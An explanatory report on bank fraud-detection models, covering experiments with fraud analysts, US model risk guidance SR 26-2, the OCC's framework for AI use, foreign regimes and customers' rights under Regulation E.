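The number of cases also depends on the regulator's priorities, so a fall in orders after 2024 would be poor evidence that banks had improved. *CFPB Pending Enforcement Actions Memo* (2025), by the campaign group Protect Borrowers, lists a suit that the CFPB filed in December 2024 against JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo over fraud on the payment network Zelle. The CFPB dropped the suit in March 2025. It concerned too little protection against fraud, not wrongful freezes, but a regulator that drops one kind of case may also bring fewer of another. The CFPB has since released U.S. Bank from its order too, and the *Order Terminating the Consent Order*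 (2025) waived any alleged failure to comply. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January that its own order had ended.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

A natural response is to require a person to review each of these cases. Two experiments with professional fraud analysts give some idea of how much that would help. Both used real purchases from a large online retailer and involved researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The retailer's random forest scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved purchases that scored below 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and declined those above 617, which were 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the rest, and the experiments used purchases from this uncertain group.

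*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three analysts reviewed purchases, half of them fraudulent. This study is separate from the 2022 work on account applications. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each purchase. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation of the score.

With the details alone, they decided 62% of cases correctly and took 60 seconds per case. With the score, they took 45 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as a coin toss. Explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%. Jesus and colleagues treat the fall as significant at p = 0.08, though the more usual cut-off is 0.05. Each of the first two stages also had only about 200 purchases.

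Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, used 500 purchases for each condition, and let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

They also measured mistakes in money. In their formula, approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value. Declining a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. The loss in the table is the total cost of the mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

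| What the analysts saw | Seconds per purchase | Recall | False-alarm rate | Escalated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP explanation | 67 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 66 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 58 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
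| Score and random explanation | 56 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 62 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

This time the score raised accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%. The different fraud rate alone cannot explain the reversal. At a fraud rate of 15%, the recall and false-alarm rates from the first experiment would still give lower accuracy with the score (72%) than without it (77%). The analysts may have behaved differently when the mix of cases looked more like their normal work, or the earlier fall may have been partly chance. The second experiment was larger and closer to real conditions, so its result deserves more weight.

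Human review does not look highly reliable in either result. When the analysts could see the score, they missed half of the fraud, and 58% of the purchases they declined were legitimate. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, slightly better than the analysts' decisions.

The analysts did reduce losses, however. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases were equally large, approving every purchase in the band would have lost about 13%, and declining every one would have lost 20%. The analysts' decisions lost about 9%, before counting their wages. A single threshold inside the band might have lost less than either extreme, so the analysts' advantage over the best automatic rule was probably smaller than the difference between 9% and 13%.

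### Real and random explanations

The explanations in both experiments listed the six inputs that moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The three methods for choosing the inputs were SHAP; TreeInterpreter, which follows each case through the model's decision trees; and LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case.

Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo explanations. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed details with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Genuine explanations should beat the placebos if their content is what helps, but they did not. None of the genuine methods significantly improved any measure of the decisions over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down.

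Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Recall was lower in all five conditions with an explanation, real or fake, than with the score alone. The conditions ran in a fixed order with the explanations last, so the lower recall may reflect reviewers' tiredness or growing leniency as much as the explanations themselves.

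The analysts' confidence changed more than their decisions did. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions when they saw only the purchase details, 24% when they also saw the score, and between 27% and 36% with a genuine explanation. They rated the placebo explanations poorly, so they noticed something was wrong, but they decided about as well as before. Most likely, they had learned to ignore explanations. A bank that judged an explanation tool by whether its analysts liked it would therefore be misled.

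These results concern only one retailer and three people, but they undermine the idea that showing analysts the reasons for a score is enough to make their review meaningful. Explanations may still help staff find faults in a model or tell a customer why the bank stopped a payment.

A bank that gives its analysts case summaries written by a language model should test the summaries in the same way, against the score alone. There is also a risk that analysts who are given a fluent summary will not read the full details of the purchase, which appeared beside the lists in these experiments. The bank could plant errors in a few summaries of settled cases and count how often analysts notice them.

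### Deference to the score

An analyst who simply follows the score delays the decision and signs off on it without adding an independent judgment. The experiments offer only indirect evidence of how often this happens. In the second experiment, analysts who saw the score escalated less than half as many cases and were more confident in their decisions, but they caught no more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model detected the same signals as the analysts, so relying on it let them reach the same conclusion sooner.

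In the first experiment, analysts agreed with each other less often once they saw the score, on 63% of comparisons instead of 77%. If they had all been following the score, they should have agreed more. This counts against simple deference, but only about 25 purchases in each stage went to all three analysts, and the scores all came from the uncertain band, where they gave no strong indication either way. Deference is probably a greater danger with a high score, such as 980 out of 1,000.

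Neither experiment tested this directly by showing analysts a wrong score. A bank could run that test on old cases whose outcomes it knows. It could also hide the score in a random share of live cases and compare the decisions. The rate at which analysts overrule the model is a useful warning but a poor measure of quality. If they almost never overrule it, they may be accepting its flags without checking them, or the model may be very precise, and the bank can tell which only by checking the true outcomes.

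### A minute per case

Fewer escalations may explain much of the time the score saved. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted 600 seconds for each escalated case to represent the senior analyst's work. If the averages in the table include that allowance, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds per purchase without the score and 13 of the 51 with it. The analysts' own time would then have fallen by only about six seconds, from 44 to 38.

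This matters because escalation is the step that can bring in new information, typically through further research or a call to the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues somewhat generously assumed that the senior analyst always reached the right answer. A manager who sees only that the average time has fallen can't tell whether analysts are working more efficiently or have stopped asking for help.

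The difference in staff time is large but not prohibitive. At 51 seconds each, reviewing the 188,000 claims that Bank of America wrongly denied would have taken two people the whole eight months. At ten minutes each, the time allowed for an escalation, it would have taken about 25 people. Disputes over benefit cards may well need longer than those over online purchases, but 25 people is still only about a sixth of the 150 needed for hour-long investigations. A bank that can't fully investigate every flagged case can still review them more briefly.

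### Reviewers who see only flagged cases

Analysts can correct only the mistakes they see. If faultless analysts reviewed every payment flagged by the model in the first section, precision would rise from 14% to 100%, but recall would stay at 80% because they would not see the fraud the model missed. The retailer's analysts also never saw the purchases the model scored as most likely to be fraudulent, because the system declined them automatically. A systematic mistake in those decisions could therefore last a long time.

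Working only on flagged cases may also give analysts a fixed idea of how much fraud to expect. In the first experiment, where half of the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts declined about a quarter when they saw only the details. In the second, where 15% were fraudulent, they declined 22%. The cases and the options differed somewhat, but the analysts seem to have declined roughly the share they were used to. If analysts at a bank do the same, they will let through much of the additional fraud when an attack fills their queue. The bank could test whether they adjust by mixing settled cases into the queue at varying fraud rates.

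### Sending each case to the right reviewer

Banks usually send analysts the cases the model is least certain about, which wastes the analysts' time if they find those cases equally hard. Suppose the model and the best available analyst each have a 40% chance of being wrong about one payment. On a second payment, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the analyst has a 2% chance. If the analyst has time to review only one, the second is the better choice, because reviewing it cuts the chance of a mistake from 20% to 2%, while reviewing the first leaves the chance at 40%.

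Methods that make this comparison are called learning to defer. For each case, the system estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to make a mistake, and what the mistake would cost. It then assigns the cases to minimize the total expected cost without giving anyone more than they can handle. A simpler approach, rejection learning, sends analysts the cases the model is unsure about without considering who will review them.

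*FiFAR* (2023) provides a public dataset for testing such methods on bank account fraud. It contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts, who differ in their biases and in the information they rely on. *FiFAR* also compares methods in 300 scenarios with limits on the analysts' capacity. Because the analysts are simulated, the dataset can include every analyst's decision on every case, which would be too expensive for a bank to collect. But simulated analysts make only the kinds of mistake they were designed to make, so success on this dataset would not show that a method works with real staff, who get tired, learn from colleagues and react to the score.

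A bank would also struggle to estimate its analysts' error rates. Usually only one analyst reviews a case, and the bank has no reliable labels for the payments that analyst declines. An analyst who blocks too many honest customers could then look exceptionally good at catching fraud, and the system would send that analyst more cases. To prevent this, the bank would need several analysts to independently review each case in a random sample, and would need to confirm the outcomes with the customers.

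## What bank supervisors expect of a model

Bank supervisors concentrate on faulty models and on sound models used for the wrong purpose, two problems that reviewing cases one by one cannot fix. In the United States, their main guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

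The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance to national banks, also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

### What counts as a model

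The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and deterministic rule-based processes that don't use such theory in their design or application. This definition is narrower than the 2011 one, which didn't include the word "complex" and also mentioned mathematical theories.

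A gradient-boosted fraud model clearly meets the supervisors' definition of a model, because it combines hundreds of statistically fitted decision trees to estimate the chance of fraud. A churn model built the same way also meets it, even if the bank relies on it very little, because the definition doesn't depend on how important the model is.

It is less clear whether a logistic regression counts as a model. A churn score with five inputs and five weights is statistical and produces an estimate, but a clerk could calculate it by hand, and the agencies do not define "complex". A bank that wanted to classify fewer of its tools as models could argue that the score is too simple to count. A supervisor could reply that estimating the weights is difficult even if applying them is easy. The supervisor's argument is stronger, because leakage, drift and missing outcomes can ruin a five-input regression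 too.

### Inherent risk, exposure, purpose and materiality

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models, including from decisions based on their output.

A model's inherent risk grows with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. It also depends on the quality of the inputs and the limits of the data. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure this, for example by the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose is a matter of judgement. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement or to manage its financial risks.

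A model's exposure and purpose determine its materiality, and the bank judges the model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk in light of that materiality. A neural network trained on doubtful labels has high inherent risk, but it is hardly material if it only decides which leaflet to enclose with a statement. A simple, well-tested regression that sets the interest rate on $20 billion of savings has low inherent risk but is highly material.

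The agencies add that even an accurate model can carry high risk if the bank misuses it. The bank in the previous section misused its model when it froze accounts at a threshold chosen for declining purchases.

Supervisors also advise banks to assess risk across models, since several can fail together. Fraud and churn models often draw on the same payment records. If that feed breaks, the fraud model lacks data on recent spending, and in the churn model's data customers appear to have stopped using their cards. One model's output can also affect the other's. If the fraud model blocks two of a customer's payments, the customer may use the card less, which raises their churn score. The bank may then offer a fee waiver, which doesn't fix the blocked payments.

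### A card-fraud model, step by step

Suppose a US bank with $50 billion in assets handles 20 million card payments a month, and its fraud model has the same error rates as the model in the first section. One payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the bank faces 20,000 attempted frauds a month. If these average $500 each, every ten-percentage-point fall in recall costs about $1 million a month. The model also flags about 100,000 legitimate payments a month.

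Exposure is therefore high, and the bank uses the model to manage a financial risk, so the model is material. Its inherent risk is also high, because labels arrive late, declined payments have no labels, and criminals change their methods in response to the model. Under SR 26-2, such a model warrants more comprehensive and rigorous oversight.

Development starts with a clear statement of purpose. For example, the bank might write that the model scores card payments so that the bank can decline them or ask the customer to confirm. This statement doesn't cover freezing accounts, so anyone who later wants to use the score for that has to raise the matter. The developers then test the model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies mention out-of-time testing and a critical look at the data's quality and relevance. They don't mention leakage by name, but a test that used leaked information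 could hardly show that the model performs as intended.

The agencies expect "effective challenge" throughout the model's life, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The challengers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to have them fixed. For the fraud model, expertise means knowing to ask whether the developers applied SMOTE before or after splitting the data. A challenger whose bonus depends on the model launching on time lacks independence. If the bank launches the model without answering a challenger's damning report, the challenger lacks standing.

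The agencies say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised, so a bank does not need a separate validation department. This helps banks with few specialists, but it also makes it easier to let developers check each other's work, and developers who share a manager and a deadline may review it too leniently.

Validation includes a review of conceptual soundness, meaning the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For a fraud model, the label deserves the closest attention. If the bank records every declined payment as fraud, the next model will learn the old one's mistakes. A validator can find this problem before running any tests by reading how the label is constructed. The agencies accept that theoretical analysis suits some models better than others, and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives.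 Comparison is probably more useful here. If a large ensemble barely beats a logistic regression on data from a later period, the bank can ask whether the extra complexity is worthwhile, whereas a SHAP ranking can mislead when several columns carry the same information.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. A bank waits months for complete labels on the card payments it approves, and it never learns the outcome of most of the payments it declines. Outcomes analysis can therefore show that the model is too lenient, but it can rarely show that the model is too strict unless the bank releases some flagged payments at random. The agencies note that the right approach depends on data availability, but they do not discuss outcomes that the bank cannot observe because of its own decisions.

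Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. For this model, the bank could track the distribution of scores every week and measure recall as labels mature. It should also decide in advance how to respond when performance falls, for example by recalibrating the model, rebuilding it or manually adjusting its output (an overlay). SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval. A yearly check would be far too slow for fraud, given how far the Mastercard researchers' models declined within six months.

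### Using a model before validation is complete

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as when there is an urgent business need. In those cases, they consider it sound practice to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

Suppose a new kind of card fraud appears on a Friday. By Monday, the fraud team has a retrained model that catches it, but full validation would take six weeks. In the meantime, the bank could use the new model to choose which customers to ask for confirmation, and keep using the old model to decline payments. It could also cap the number of extra alerts and set a date to shut off the new model unless somebody has validated it by then.

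The exception for urgent needs is weak because the agencies do not define urgency. Criminals keep looking for new methods, so a bank that retrains its model every night could claim an urgent need every night. The bank would do better to validate the whole retraining procedure, including the automatic tests that each new version must pass, and to validate it again whenever it changes. The agencies seem to leave room for this, since they say the timing of validation varies with the frequency and scope of model changes.

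### A churn model that the bank deems immaterial

The same bank scores its customers for churn each month, and its call centre offers $50 to each of the 2,000 with the highest scores. The programme costs at most $1.2 million a year. No regulation requires it, and a mistake seems unlikely to harm the bank much, so the bank may reasonably judge the model immaterial.

The agencies say that risk management for an immaterial model may consist of identifying it and monitoring its performance and the conditions under which it could become material. The bank would record the model's owner, purpose and data in its inventory of models in use or development. Each month, it would compare predicted departures with actual ones. It would also list what would make it reconsider whether the model is immaterial, for example a campaign budget above $5 million or any use of the scores to set prices.

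The bank's exposure may be larger than the cost of the offers. In the South American trial described earlier, calls to customers raised churn by 3.6 percentage points. The same effect here would drive away 72 of each month's 2,000 customers. If each was worth $2,000, the bank would lose $144,000 a month, more than the $100,000 it spent on offers. That is still trivial for a bank of this size, so the classification stands. But a monthly report on how well the scores predict departures would not reveal the loss. The bank also needs to monitor the campaign by leaving a random group of high-scoring customers uncalled.

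The classification should change if a product manager starts using the scores to set savings rates. On $20 billion of deposits, a tenth of a percentage point is worth $20 million a year, so the model becomes material even though its code has not changed. SR 26-2 describes it as sound practice to analyze the new use further and review the existing controls. But the person who should report the new use is often the person who wants it, and gains nothing from a longer approval process. The bank can guard against this by checking which other systems read the scores, instead of relying on staff to report it.

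### How much force the guidance has

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have unusually many models or unusually complex ones, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. A lender with $5 billion in assets that automates all its loan approvals might well fall into that group.

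The guidance contains no enforceable standards, even for the largest banks. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for having no model inventory, but can act if losing track of its models leads the bank to break the law or puts its safety at risk.

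This was a smaller change than it sounds, because rules that the agencies adopted in 2021 had already barred examiners from criticising a bank just for departing from guidance. Some banks and examiners nevertheless treated parts of SR 11-7 as compulsory. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not have to validate their models every year, which FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes as correcting earlier misinterpretations.

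The exception for unsafe or unsound practices has also become narrower. Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) lists a new OCC and FDIC rule on such practices among the measures that reduced supervisory standards. The version the agencies proposed in October 2025 tied the term to material harm to the bank's financial condition or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A model that wrongly froze a few thousand accounts would rarely meet that test, because it would barely affect the bank's finances.

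The OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not lead to a similar response against a community bank, according to an OCC announcement reposted in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

### Is a filter of three fixed rules a model?

Bank of America's fraud filter rejected a claim if any one of three indicators was present. Such a filter is probably not a model under the wording of SR 26-2, because it is deterministic, has few parts, and outputs a yes or a no instead of an estimate.

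Whether a set of rules counts as a model may depend on where the rules came from. Suppose an analyst writes a filter that rejects a claim if it exceeds $1,000, if the account is less than 30 days old, or if the customer has just changed address. At another bank, an algorithm trained on last year's claims produces a decision tree with the same three conditions. The two filters treat every claim identically, but the agencies exclude a rule-based process from their definition of a model only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins its design or use. Statistical theory clearly underpins the tree, which also provides an estimated fraud rate for each group of claims. The tree may still be too simple to count as a model.

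Even the analyst's filter might rest on a statistical estimate, for example if the analyst chose $1,000 because 99% of honest claims were smaller. Whether the filter is a model would then depend on how the analyst chose the threshold, possibly years ago and without recording the reason.

One practical argument for leaving such filters out is that staff can see what a rule does by reading it, and a large bank may have hundreds of them. Validating 300 rules at five working days each would occupy about seven people for a year, leaving them less time for models that nobody can understand by reading.

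However, reading a rule does not show how many honest people it will stop. Three indicators that each look harmless can together flag 14% of honest claims, as in the earlier example, and only a test on claims with known outcomes would reveal this. A filter that decides the claims of 100,000 people has greater consequences than most churn models, and the bank still has to control it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. But this does not specifically require the bank to measure the false-alarm rate, and with no validator assigned to the filter, quite possibly nobody will measure it.

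### Does a customer's missed rent count?

The agencies refer to adverse financial consequences but do not say whose. If a bank wrongly freezes a current account and the customer cannot pay the rent, it is unclear whether the customer's loss counts.

Most of the text suggests that the financial consequences it refers to are the bank's own. The agencies' examples of what model risk can lead to are losses, mistakes in the bank's accounts and reports, and poor decisions about money and risk. They measure exposure by what the output means for the bank's business. The earlier SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", without the word "financial", and included damage to the bank's reputation among its examples. Adding "financial" looks like a deliberate narrowing of the definition.

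The case for the wider reading is that missing the rent is a financial consequence in the ordinary sense, and the agencies did not limit the phrase to consequences for the bank. They also describe their examples as some "among other types of risk events". Harm to customers can also cost the bank money, as when Bank of America had to pay penalties and redress.

That last argument counts harm to the customer only to the extent that the bank expects to pay for it. Using the earlier figures, a wrongful freeze might cost the bank $20 and the customer $500. A thousand such freezes would amount to $20,000 of model risk on the narrow reading and more than $500,000 on the wide one.

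The choice affects how a bank ranks its models. Suppose one model can freeze 5,000 benefit accounts holding $800 each, and another can freeze 200 accounts holding $1 million each. By portfolio size, the second model has 50 times the exposure, $200 million against $4 million. Yet the first could leave thousands of people unable to buy food, while hardly any of the 200 wealthy customers would miss a payment. The agencies probably meant the narrow reading, but a bank that applies it literally will check its models least carefully where mistakes hurt customers most. SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from counting affected customers as a second measure of exposure, and consumer law is a reason to do so.

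### Generative AI, agents and "Super Intelligence"

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". As with the fixed rules, they leave each bank to decide on controls through its own risk management.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order from earlier that autumn, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. It lists fraud detection, credit decisions and payments among the uses that examiners may look at. The OCC says that it prepared the framework with the help of an SI system and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

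The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the sophistication of the technology. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By that standard, a three-rule filter that freezes accounts would rank as high-risk, although the April guidance probably doesn't cover it.

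The documents divide a fraud department's systems roughly by type. A gradient-boosted model that scores payments falls under SR 26-2, because the OCC says that the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic. The November framework covers a language model that summarises cases for analysts and an agent that reads alerts and freezes accounts, though the stakes are much higher with the agent.

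Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's considerations for such an agent. The bank may document what the agent can and cannot do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before the agent takes it, from a human on the loop, who watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. In the example bank, the fraud model raises about 116,000 alerts a month, or one every 22 seconds, day and night. One person watching an agent handle them all would have little practical ability to intervene. Requiring a person to approve each action would not guarantee sound decisions either, because the analysts in the earlier experiments missed a lot of fraud.

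Some systems fall on the boundary. In the eBay study described earlier, a language model wrote the rule that rewarded a payment-blocking policy during training, but the finished policy generates no text. SR 26-2 would apply if the bank considered only what runs in production. But a mistake in the language model's rule would affect every later decision, so a reviewer concerned with the source of errors would also examine that model. A cautious bank would apply both sets of considerations, which overlap a great deal.

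The November framework has even less formal force than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks will very likely assess themselves anyway, because they want to know what an examiner might ask.

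Examiners were asking about AI well before November. In June, a source told Reuters that AI came up in every bank examination, and others said that regulators wanted to understand banks' practices and were not yet being prescriptive (The Daily Record, 2026). By October, three US regulators were asking about advanced models, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). They wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions concern security and stability, so a bank could answer them all well and still wrongly decline 100,000 payments a month.

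### State examiners and a promised consultation

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, released its own AI framework for examiners on 16 September 2026. It is a resource for assessing state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request, and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). It also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

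State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these are far below $30 billion in assets, so the state framework could affect more banks than SR 26-2 does, though not the ones with the most customers. If a small bank buys a fraud model with a built-in text generator, a state examiner may be the first to raise the issue.

In April the federal agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have published it by early December. The OCC's November framework does not replace the request, because the OCC is only one of the agencies and used the framework to advise examiners on what to consider, not to ask banks and the public what the rules should be.

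### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. It has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It covers all their models, not just those for capital, and each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

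The British definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it covers a language model that writes case summaries. Under SS1/23, a bank should also consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to decision rules it does not class as a model, if the rules are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. Several dozen interacting fraud rules would plausibly meet both conditions. A filter of three rules is material if it decides thousands of claims, but it is hardly complex, so even the British wording might not cover it.

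The British approach accounts more easily for a customer's missed rent. The regulator counts breaches of law and damage to reputation among the consequences of model risk, and a bank can measure a model's materiality by the number of customers affected. By that measure, the model for 5,000 benefit accounts would rank above the one for 200 wealthy customers.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, the 2017 version applies to banks and other deposit-takers. The new guideline covers every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers, and expects each to apply it in proportion to its size and risks. Its definition of a model includes AI methods and the application of judgemental assumptions to data, so three indicators that an experienced investigator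 picked by judgement would arguably count as a model.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk rather than on models in general. It consulted on them from November 2025 to the end of January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition after the final version, so they could not take full effect before 2027. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. Three handwritten rules would probably fall outside the guidelines, since they are not AI in the usual sense.

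| | Position in December 2026 | Institutions covered | Generative AI | Three hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Applies since April 2026 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Excluded | Probably outside |
| UK, SS1/23 | Applies since May 2024 | Banks using their own models for capital | Within the wording | Outside unless complex and material |
| Canada, new E-23 | Applies from May 2027 | All federally regulated institutions | Included | Arguably inside |
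| Singapore, AI guidelines | Consultation closed in January 2026 | All financial institutions | Included | Probably outside |

A bank that operates in all four countries may find it simplest to keep one inventory based on the widest definition and mark which entries are relevant to each supervisor. This incentive doesn't apply to banks that operate only in the United States.

### Too lax or too heavy?

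Those who find the American approach too lax have focused on AI agents and examiners' powers. State attorneys general warned Congress in September that AI threatens the financial system. Federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and the attorneys general want Congress to move the opposite way (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Those policies are separate from SR 26-2, but because SR 26-2 carries no criticism of its own, its effect depends heavily on what else an examiner may do.

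Others think that existing duties fill much of the gap. Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that the exclusion does not free banks from confronting the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use now, even without new rules.

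The complaint that the old regime was too heavy is harder to document. The agencies say that they acted partly on industry feedback but do not report what banks told them. The OCC's correction on annual validation is the clearest evidence that SR 11-7 had become more burdensome in practice than intended, but it concerns community banks, while the new guidance mainly addresses large ones. Senior officials clearly sympathise with the complaint. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

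The record under SR 11-7 does not settle the argument. Bank of America introduced its filter in 2020, nine years after the stricter guidance took effect, and most of Wells Fargo's account freezes also happened under it. Those cases suggest that the old guidance did not protect customers very well. But it may have prevented other failures that never became public, and neither bank's system was obviously a model under the guidance's definition.

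For a fraud model, the main trade-off in validation is between delay and mistakes. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, with 20 million payments a month, has a retrained model that would raise recall by ten points. Waiting for validation then costs about $1 million a month in fraud. But the new model might contain a fault, which validation would find, that doubles false alarms, adding 100,000 a month. If each false alarm costs the bank $20, the fault would cost it $2 million a month, so waiting saves the bank money only if the chance of such a fault is above one in two. If the bank also counts $100 of harm to the customer for each false alarm, the fault costs $12 million a month, and waiting is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 12. Validation that costs the bank more than it saves can therefore still be worthwhile once customers' losses are included.

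## Legal duties to customers affected by a score

Customers cannot enforce the guidance that supervisors write for banks, but they do have enforceable rights, spread across payment, credit, data protection and equality law. How much these laws help depends on whether the customer needs an investigation, an explanation, a decision by a person, equal treatment or their money back.

### An investigation within ten days

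In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation E, require a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an error in an electronic payment, including an unauthorised payment. According to *Error Resolutions Under Regulation E*, a guide from the banking software company Temenos, the customer has 60 days to report an error, counted from the first statement that shows it. A phone call is enough if the customer identifies the account and says what went wrong, although the bank can ask for written confirmation.

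The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or 20 if the account is new. It can generally take longer only if it first credits the account with the disputed amount and any interest due, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* explains. The article also reports that bank examiners have found institutions that missed the deadline without crediting the customer.

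Suppose a thief takes $3,000 from an established account, and the customer calls the bank on Monday 7 December 2026. The bank must finish investigating by 21 December or provisionally credit the money. It may hold back up to $50 in some cases but must let the customer spend the rest (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*). It then has until 21 January, 45 days after the call, to reach a decision. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for new accounts, card purchases in shops and transfers abroad. If the bank finds no error, it must say so in writing within three business days and tell the customer they can request the documents it used (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*).

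A bank may use a score to decide which reports to investigate first, but a high score does not end its duty to investigate. The Act requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. If the bank had no reasonable basis for rejecting the report, a court can award three times the customer's losses. In January 2026 a federal judge let 123 people with Nevada benefit cards pursue most of their claims against Bank of America, including claims under the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

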